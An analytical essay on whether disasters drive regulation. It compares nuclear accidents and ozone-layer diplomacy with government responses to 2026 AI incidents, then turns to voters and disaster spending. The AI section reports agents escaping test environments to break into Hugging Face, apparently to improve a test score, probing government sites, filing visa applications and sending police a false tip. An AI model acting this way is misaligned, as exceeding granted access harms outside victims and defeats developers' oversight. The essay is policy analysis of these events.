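On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction, further equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led the American regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning. The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within nine months. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, although historians often blame it for the decline of nuclear power in the United States.

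Other governments studied the accident and changed their training and emergency plans, but didn't negotiate a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary safety standards, and in 1982 it began sending expert teams to plants when governments invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it published non-binding guidelines on how states should share information and help each other after a nuclear accident.

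A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted this only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people and later resettled another 210,000. Fallout contaminated farmland in several other countries. The secrecy exposed a gap in international law, because no general treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident.

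In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, IAEA members adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. It helped that the agency had experts on the subject, that the Soviet Union was already a member, and that negotiators could start from existing guidelines. Still, governments have sometimes moved fairly quickly without such a body. They negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 14 months, outside the usual disarmament forum.

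Governments also agreed on the conventions quickly partly because the obligations were limited. States must report accidents that could affect other countries, and the conventions provide a framework for sending help, but they set no safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties.

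In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international severity scale, as Chernobyl had. That September, IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to include stricter design rules, but in 2015 its parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

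The response to Fukushima may have been weaker than the response to Chernobyl because Fukushima did little harm outside Japan. It may also have been weaker because the Chernobyl conventions already covered notification and assistance. That left safety standards, on which governments had struggled to agree even after Chernobyl. Both explanations could be true, and comparing two accidents cannot show how much each mattered.

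National responses to Fukushima varied far more than the harm did. Germany, which is about 9,000 kilometres away and suffered no damage, decided within months to close all its reactors, while several other countries reviewed their plants and kept them running. Kingdon's model explains Germany's decision well. A solution was ready because an earlier government had legislated for a phase-out in 2002, and nuclear power was unpopular with voters.

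### The ozone layer before the hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

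DuPont was then the largest CFC producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other companies paid $3–5 million for academic research into the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. A spokesman warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

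The delay only partly worked. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and Oregon banned spray cans that contained them. Other large companies did the same as Johnson Wax, and federal agencies then phased out most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments imposed weaker restrictions, and their producers kept selling to aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American restrictions.

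Pressure for further rules then faded. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate other uses, DuPont helped organise an industry lobby against the plan. Reports from the American National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimated loss of ozone from 10 to 15 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

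During this quiet period, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised negotiations that led to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The convention required countries to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. However, it allowed them to add binding protocols later, and the conference that adopted it asked UNEP to prepare a protocol on CFCs, for adoption in 1987 if possible.

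Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. The discovery therefore did not start the treaty process. If it made a difference, it was by making the Montreal Protocol stronger or more likely to succeed.

### From the hole to the Montreal Protocol

The size of the ozone hole surprised atmospheric scientists, who had expected ozone to decline gradually. They disagreed over whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the hole still broke the political stalemate, because a frightening image attracted attention that a declining trend never could have. In the spring of 1986, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA declared that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

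In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a protocol limiting worldwide CFC emissions. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the announcement split an industry that had until then opposed international restrictions almost unanimously. Secretary of State George Shultz promoted a strong treaty, although the administration he served in generally disliked regulation, and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises between governments.

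Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production by around the end of the century and restricted trade with non-members. Falkner calls the agreement only a partial solution, and most of the progress came from later revisions. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica soon provided strong evidence that chlorine compounds caused the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 per cent on average. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries. The protocol has since eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990.

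The discovery of the ozone hole probably sped up this process considerably, but we can't know by how much. Governments had already planned to negotiate a protocol, and they might have strengthened a weak one anyway because of the later evidence on chlorine.

### What historians dispute about DuPont

DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. In a public statement in September 1986, it explained that CFC production was growing again, that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if high growth continued, and that nobody could define a safe rate of growth. Two of its own scientists had reached similar conclusions that summer. The company did not mention the ozone hole, which had been discovered sixteen months earlier, and it cited measurements showing no persistent change in total global ozone over twenty years. This suggests the hole influenced the company mainly through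 politics, if at all.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered more. CFCs had become a poor business because American producers had too many factories after losing the aerosol market, and the real price had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while cheap CFCs remained available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the price, a 40 per cent share would bring in twice the original revenue (0.4 × 5), although the new chemicals also cost more to make.

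The threat of domestic regulation gave DuPont a further motive. One of its managers and the director of the industry lobby believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty would also bind European competitors, and it would probably be milder than what the EPA wanted. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was calling for a complete phase-out within ten.

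A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision to stop producing CFCs. That may be true, but money could still have influenced the decision, because according to Maxwell and Briscoe the company had made the important commercial choice two years earlier. Some observers suspected that DuPont switched because its CFC patents were expiring, but company officials denied it, and Maxwell and Briscoe found no evidence to contradict them.

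Historians also differ on how hard DuPont pushed for cuts. According to Smith (1998), the company led the opposition until 1985, then lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for more aggressive cuts than governments had planned. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners, quotes the company denying that the evidence called for dramatic cuts and accuses it of planning to control the market for replacements. The accounts may differ partly because they cover different dates, since DuPont's position changed substantially within two years. When the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, an environmental lawyer called this a "late conversion" (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times).

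Another dispute is whether technology led to regulation or the reverse. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes made governments willing to act. According to Falkner, DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. But in a 1986 statement, the company estimated that it would take roughly five years to bring them into large-scale use, and only if there were incentives to do so. The best reading is that research had shown substitutes to be possible, and regulation then made them worth producing.

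DuPont's plan worked less well than the company hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed the extra profits from restricted CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. The profit explanation could still be right, because it depends on what DuPont expected in 1986.

### Five proposed conditions

A comparison of historical warning shots, written for people who work on AI governance, argues that these events lead to international agreements when five conditions are already in place: an established institution can bring countries together and draft a treaty quickly, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders so that several countries have a stake, a solution is ready to use, and political incentives favour cooperation. The last two conditions come from Kingdon, and the others are more specific to international agreements.

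The nuclear and ozone cases compare as follows.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | No | Expected worldwide | Yes | Little |
| Clear cause | Yes | Disputed until after the treaty | Yes | Yes |
| Existing institution | IAEA | UNEP | IAEA | IAEA |
| Ready solution | For domestic reform | Partly | Yes | Partly |
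| Political alignment | For domestic reform | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | Not for binding rules |
| International result | No treaty | Binding protocol after 28 months | Two conventions after 5 months | Non-binding plan after 6 months |

Cross-border harm matches the outcomes best, since it was present or expected in both cases that led to treaties and mostly absent in the other two. Every case had an existing institution, so that factor cannot explain the differences, and we cannot tell from these cases whether it is necessary. Having a well-understood cause matches the outcomes poorly. Investigators understood Three Mile Island and Fukushima well and no treaty followed, while governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole.

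With so few cases, a good fit is weak evidence. If each of five conditions were present in two of the four cases, chosen at random, a given condition would have a 1 in 6 chance of matching the two treaties exactly. The chance that at least one of the five would match is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 per cent.

COVID-19 shows that harm across borders is not enough to make governments agree quickly. The pandemic affected every country and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement.

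According to the same comparison, AI would probably meet these conditions poorly. If an AI system disrupted financial markets, investigators might struggle to tell whether the cause was the model, the way a bank used it or an attack by a third party. No international body combines technical expertise on AI with the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986. The difficulty of finding the cause is less worrying given the ozone case, in which enough governments were willing to act under uncertainty. The lack of such a body is a more practical problem, because somebody would have to organise the negotiations.

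### Chatham House on an AI crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions. They attribute this to competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions, the information and money that companies hold, and disagreement over basic facts. They think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They do not want a crisis, and they acknowledge that past ones have not reliably produced good governance.

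On one account, four factors determine what a crisis leads to. The first is framing, because leaders can justify exceptional measures for a shared threat but not for an isolated failure. The second is a legitimate authority that can take decisions other bodies would normally block. The third is an existing route, such as a legal mandate or an international forum, through which that authority can turn its decisions into action. The fourth is whether the important parties have enough reason to keep the reforms once the emergency is over.

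Wilkinson and colleagues base this account on desk research, interviews and three cases. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments then agreed stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold and turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the British health service £92 million. The attack led to reforms in Britain but few international ones. They present the third case, COVID-19, as an example of failure.

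They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, and it occurs in a field where people respect technical experts and already have ways to coordinate. An infrastructure or financial failure that hit every major economy would fit this description, but a disaster that gave one country an advantage over its rivals would not.

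Chernobyl counts against the condition of equal harm. It hurt the Soviet Union far more than any other country and invited blame, yet governments agreed on two conventions within months. The paper also credits WannaCry with helping to clarify what states must not do in cyberspace, but according to its own notes, the relevant UN norms date from 2015. The attack came two years later, so it may have strengthened support for the norms but did not produce them.

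The paper's most practical recommendation is that governments draft treaties in advance. Before a crisis, they would agree on the scope, main obligations and technical language of an AI treaty, and divide it into modules that negotiators could select to suit what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and a draft amendment existed for years before enough governments supported it. This is good evidence that a draft helps. It also shows that governments can reach a binding agreement without a disaster, since none preceded the amendment.

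The paper also recommends giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up direct lines between governments, and improving how companies share information with them. These measures would be useful in a crisis even if the larger theory is wrong.

### How researchers chose the cases

Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases that differed in impact and government response. The study of warning shots used well-documented events that AI writers already discuss. Both selection methods are reasonable for finding possible mechanisms, but neither gives a fair sample of disasters. Events often become famous because of what followed, while researchers overlook events that governments ignored or concealed. In 1957, for example, an explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant contaminated a large area, and the authorities kept it secret for decades.

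A more systematic approach would include every event above some threshold. About seven nuclear accidents have been rated 5 or higher on the seven-point international scale, and only Chernobyl led to new binding conventions within a year. This suggests that serious accidents in general rarely prompt such a quick response, although some of the seven became known only much later or happened before the relevant institutions existed.

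A further problem is that researchers identified the conditions after they knew the outcomes. Political alignment is especially hard to judge without knowing the outcome. In 1985, when the ozone hole became known, the American government was hostile to regulation and DuPont led the opposition, so an observer would probably have considered the politics unfavourable. They look favourable now because we know both later changed position. A theory cannot predict anything if its conditions can be judged only once the result is known. The claim that governments act once the consequences of inaction become serious enough has the same weakness, because any failure to act can be explained by saying the consequences were not yet serious enough.

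The two accounts classify COVID-19, the case they share, differently. Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a failure that produced few lasting international institutions, while the warning-shot comparison describes the response as an unprecedented effort at cooperation with serious limitations. Anyone testing these theories would have to decide in advance what counts as success.

Studies that start from crises also leave out risks that governments addressed without a crisis. Asteroid impacts are the clearest example, because no asteroid has caused mass deaths in recorded history. In 1998 the American space agency NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, a target it reached slightly late. In 2005 Congress added a target for asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which NASA missed by a large margin. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed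 a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

Events helped keep asteroid and comet impacts on the agenda. In 1994 astronomers watched a comet strike Jupiter, and in 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. But the asteroid programme had advantages that CFC controls lacked. The early searches cost only a few million dollars a year, no industry stood to lose from them, and the United States could carry them out without anyone's agreement. Governments have made less progress where cooperation is required, and no treaty settles who would decide whether to deflect an asteroid.

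This comparison suggests that a crisis matters most where a policy has strong opponents or needs the consent of rival states. Limits on frontier AI face both obstacles. Governments face less of either when they fund research into AI risks or build their own expertise, so they could do much of that without waiting for a disaster. For the harder measures, researchers could avoid hindsight bias by rating the five conditions soon after an event and publishing their predictions before governments respond. They could have done this for the AI incidents of 2026.

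## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, had accessed outside systems without permission. The incidents seem to have done little lasting damage, but they showed that developers could lose control of their models. They are therefore an early test of whether a warning shot will move governments to act on AI.

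### What happened and who revealed it

The best-known incident began on 11 July, when about 700 OpenAI agents left a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). The agents were apparently trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

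| Incident | Became public | Revealed by | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Victim, then developer | Senate investigation (10 September) and hearing (30 September); California lawsuit (16 November) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests, from April | 30 July | Developer | Federal subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (confirmed 15 October) |
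| OpenAI agents probe US government websites in the summer | By 25 September | Developer | White House accord (29 September) |
| An Anthropic test model submits 20 US visa applications, in May and August | 9 October | Government, after the developer reported it | Reporting directive to all AI companies (9 October) |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | By 9 October | Police and developer | Same directive |

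Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that occurred during their own tests. In Australia, an AI agent reached a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

In most of these incidents, unlike Birkland's focusing events, the developer could know what had happened well before the public and policymakers did. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. A developer that is slow to find or report an incident delays any political response to it. Developers have less control over this timing when there is an outside victim, such as Hugging Face, which went public first.

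The public may also know about only a minority of the incidents. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 of those incidents public, according to SGGP, citing NBC News. If that is right, more than 50 incidents could not have influenced voters or most legislators. Journalists publicized the known incidents but seem to have uncovered few of them. Axios, for example, learned about the visa applications from officials.

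### Inquiries in Washington

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Other senators sent their own questions, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described as a sign of growing concern in Washington.

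On 30 September Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He proposed that AI developers face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that agents now do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

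Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy were preparing a liability bill at the time. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, compares such a law to holding a car manufacturer liable because robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison has some force where a criminal uses an AI system to commit a crime. It does not fit the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outsider told them to attack. The bill also faced a political obstacle, according to RedState, because two of Hawley's Republican colleagues, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China at the hearing. The site thought the proposal was unlikely to pass so late in this Congress, which ends in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

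The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). The investigation became public at the end of September. On 15 October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

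A court can enforce the subpoenas, but they require the companies to provide information, not to test their models more safely. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so its case is likely to depend on whether the companies misled people or failed to take reasonable precautions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The accord provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to protections against models entering systems unintentionally. Trump called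 the accord "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

The accord could replace regulation or become the basis for it. The vice president presented it as proof that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

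On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates that made the accord easier to check. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have completed a compliance review by an independent board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit, especially if each company writes its own standards.

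### A directive without penalties

On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In its first public action five days later, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the task force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. However, Curi and colleagues pointed out that it named no penalties or means of enforcement.

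Clayton later made the directive sound less settled. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said on 17 October that the task force was developing an incident-reporting process, and he cited the visa applications as a reason for considering mandatory reporting. The task force would have had little need to consider this if reporting had already been a legal duty. The directive is best understood as a strong demand from officials who can pressure companies in other ways. For example, Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC.

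The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report on biosecurity, the control of models, and risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

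### California's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public) and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public it was testing them under strict controls. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

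In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. If every developer has the problem, that is a reason to regulate all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. The published reports are better evidence in its favour, although the dispute over the 80 incidents is partly about how complete its disclosures were.

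Bonta wants a court to order safer testing and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, although a court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models would therefore probably matter more than the penalty, but it could take years to obtain. Californian cities and counties sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled the case in 2019.

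### Australia and the European Union

Outside the United States, governments mainly asked questions. Australia held a parliamentary hearing, and the European Commission requested information in August.

The Commission already had stronger powers than the White House. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so the July intrusion did not bring about the new powers. A mild response from the Commission is less surprising than one from the White House because the European Union had less need for a new law.

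### Which responses the incidents caused

A government action that looks like a response to an incident may have been coming anyway. The clearest example is an Illinois law on audits of AI developers, which the governor signed on 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face intrusion began. Someone comparing AI laws at the start and end of the summer could easily have attributed the Illinois law to the intrusion.

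A response is more likely to have been caused by the incident if work on it began afterward, officials gave the incident as their reason, and the measure addresses what went wrong. Hawley's investigation, the reporting directive and California's lawsuit meet all three criteria. The FTC's investigation began before the incident, although the questions about safety incidents in its subpoenas suggest that later events influenced its direction. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to chatbot users, which has little to do with the escaped agents.

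The accord is harder to classify as a response to the incidents. Its provision on unintended access to other systems closely matches them, and Trump signed it within days of OpenAI's disclosure about government websites. But its audits and board committees are general tools of corporate oversight, and companies had their own reasons to agree to something milder than a law. The incidents probably affected the accord's timing and part of its content, but nothing shows whether there would have been an accord without them.

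| Response | Link to the incidents | Stage | New binding rule for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | None | Adopted policy | Yes |
| FTC investigation | Began earlier, now covers the incidents | Implementation of existing law | No |
| European Commission's requests | Followed the July disclosures | Recognition | No |
| Australian hearing | Followed the Medicare case | Recognition | No |
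| Senate investigation and hearing | Direct | Recognition | No |
| White House accord | Partial | Commitment, mainly by companies | No |
| Reporting directive | Direct | Commitment | No known penalty |
| California lawsuit | Direct | Implementation of existing law | Only if a court orders one |

By early December, none of the government responses to the incidents had brought a new binding rule on AI developers into force. California passed AI laws in 2026, but its legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the incidents can at most have affected the final text or the vote.

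Officials responded at the two ends of the process, by recognising the problem or enforcing existing laws, and adopted almost no new policy in between. This makes sense because an attorney general can sue under an existing law without anyone's agreement, while a new law needs a majority. The laws in force before an incident therefore largely determine how a government can respond in the first few months. Even the accord is a borderline government commitment, since the companies made most of its promises.

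### The conditions for international action

The 2026 incidents met some of the five proposed conditions for international agreement better than others. These conditions are an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, a ready solution and favourable politics.

The immediate cause of the Hugging Face attack was unusually clear. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within about ten days of the start and published a detailed report in August. This counts against the worry that investigators would be unable to tell what an AI system had done, although the task was easier because the developer was running the agents and had an interest in cooperating. The deeper cause is disputed: Bonta blames one company's culture, while OpenAI describes an industry-wide problem, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

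The incidents affected systems in at least two countries, but the harm was small. Part of a solution was available. Europe already required incident reports and Illinois had just legislated on audits, but neither measure would reliably stop an agent from escaping. No international body had both the technical knowledge and the authority to bring governments together, and the American government did not favour binding rules.

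In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, a modest result and the only international one so far. The five conditions would have predicted no treaty, and there was none, but this only weakly supports the theory because most events don't lead to a treaty.

### Explanations for the weak response

One explanation is that the incidents did too little visible harm. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. However, the response was not proportional to the harm. The task force used the administration's toughest language about the harmless visa applications, whereas the larger Hugging Face intrusion had prompted no comparable demand from the White House in July. The visa case involved the government's own website, which may have made it harder to dismiss. It also came after Trump had created a body whose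 job was to respond, and after several other incidents. Those earlier incidents may have contributed to the stronger response, which would fit research suggesting that policy windows usually open after a series of events rather than a single one.

Companies may also have reduced the pressure for new laws by acting first. OpenAI says it has isolated its test environments more thoroughly, restricted network access and increased monitoring. The nuclear industry also took voluntary measures after Three Mile Island, but it did so alongside a public regulator. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so voluntary measures there have to replace regulation rather than add to it. Still, Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure, and California sued despite OpenAI's reforms.

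Official opposition to regulation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The vice president stated his preference openly, and senators from the governing party argued that the country must not fall behind China. Clayton wants companies to answer for harm but also wants to avoid "holding people back". Federal and California officials faced the same intrusion and only the state went to court, which suggests that federal opposition mattered. The comparison is imperfect because Bonta is a Democrat with different legal powers and OpenAI is based in his state. Federal opposition also cannot explain why Australia's response went no further than a hearing.

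The last explanation is that governments have not had enough time. Only twenty weeks, including a midterm election, passed between Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and the meeting on 3 December. The Chernobyl conventions took about that long, but the Montreal Protocol and the AI Act took far longer, so the lack of a new American law so far is only weak evidence that there won't be one.

These explanations may all be partly true, but they imply different outcomes in 2027. If time was the main obstacle, the task force's recommendations should lead to a reporting rule with penalties, and a liability bill should make progress in the new Congress. If opposition was the main obstacle, the accord will probably remain voluntary even if companies miss its deadlines. A further incident that seriously hurt people would test the first explanation, because a lack of visible harm could not easily explain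 a weak response to it.

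## Elections, democracy and state capacity

If voters give little credit for preventing a disaster, elections may discourage governments from spending on prevention. Yet some elected governments have accepted large costs for distant benefits, and democracies have generally promised more on climate change than autocracies. Whether a government can keep its promises also depends on state capacity.

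### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in each county. Relief spending pays for harm that has already happened, such as farmers' lost crops. Preparedness spending covers flood defences, firefighter training and hurricane planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about a sixteenth as much.

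The researchers totaled each county's relief spending and preparedness spending over the three years before an election and compared them with the vote for the president's party. They controlled for fixed differences between counties and between elections, disaster damage, and the party's previous vote share. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending had no detectable association with the vote. The estimate was slightly below zero, and its margin of error included a gain of at most about 0.1 points.

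Counties that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote received 1.8 per cent more relief. The regressions control for past support, but a president might also send money to places where the party was already gaining votes, so the estimated effect of relief on votes may be too high. The difference between the estimated effects of relief and preparedness spending is harder to explain this way.

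Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness was followed by about 0.1 per cent less damage in the next four-year election cycle. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, and the damage avoided was $49.4 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Including later years, and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone, but even the low end exceeds the cost. These are averages, so the next project might achieve less if the government has already built the most urgent ones. But the figures count only damage to property and crops, not lives saved.

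The data do not support impatience as the reason voters failed to reward the spending. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the last year before an election should have mattered most, but the results were similar for spending over one year and over three. If voters credited the wrong president for slow projects, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within a single term, and they did not. They also did not reward large projects more than small ones.

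Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris. This might also explain why they did not reward preparedness spending, almost all of which goes to shared benefits such as levees. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it when they received it personally.

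### Spending that voters cannot check

A voter who sees a new flood barrier may not know whether the town needed it or the mayor wanted to give a friend's company a contract. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model this uncertainty mathematically, with voters who don't know politicians' motives. These voters are fully rational and certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect these politicians at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

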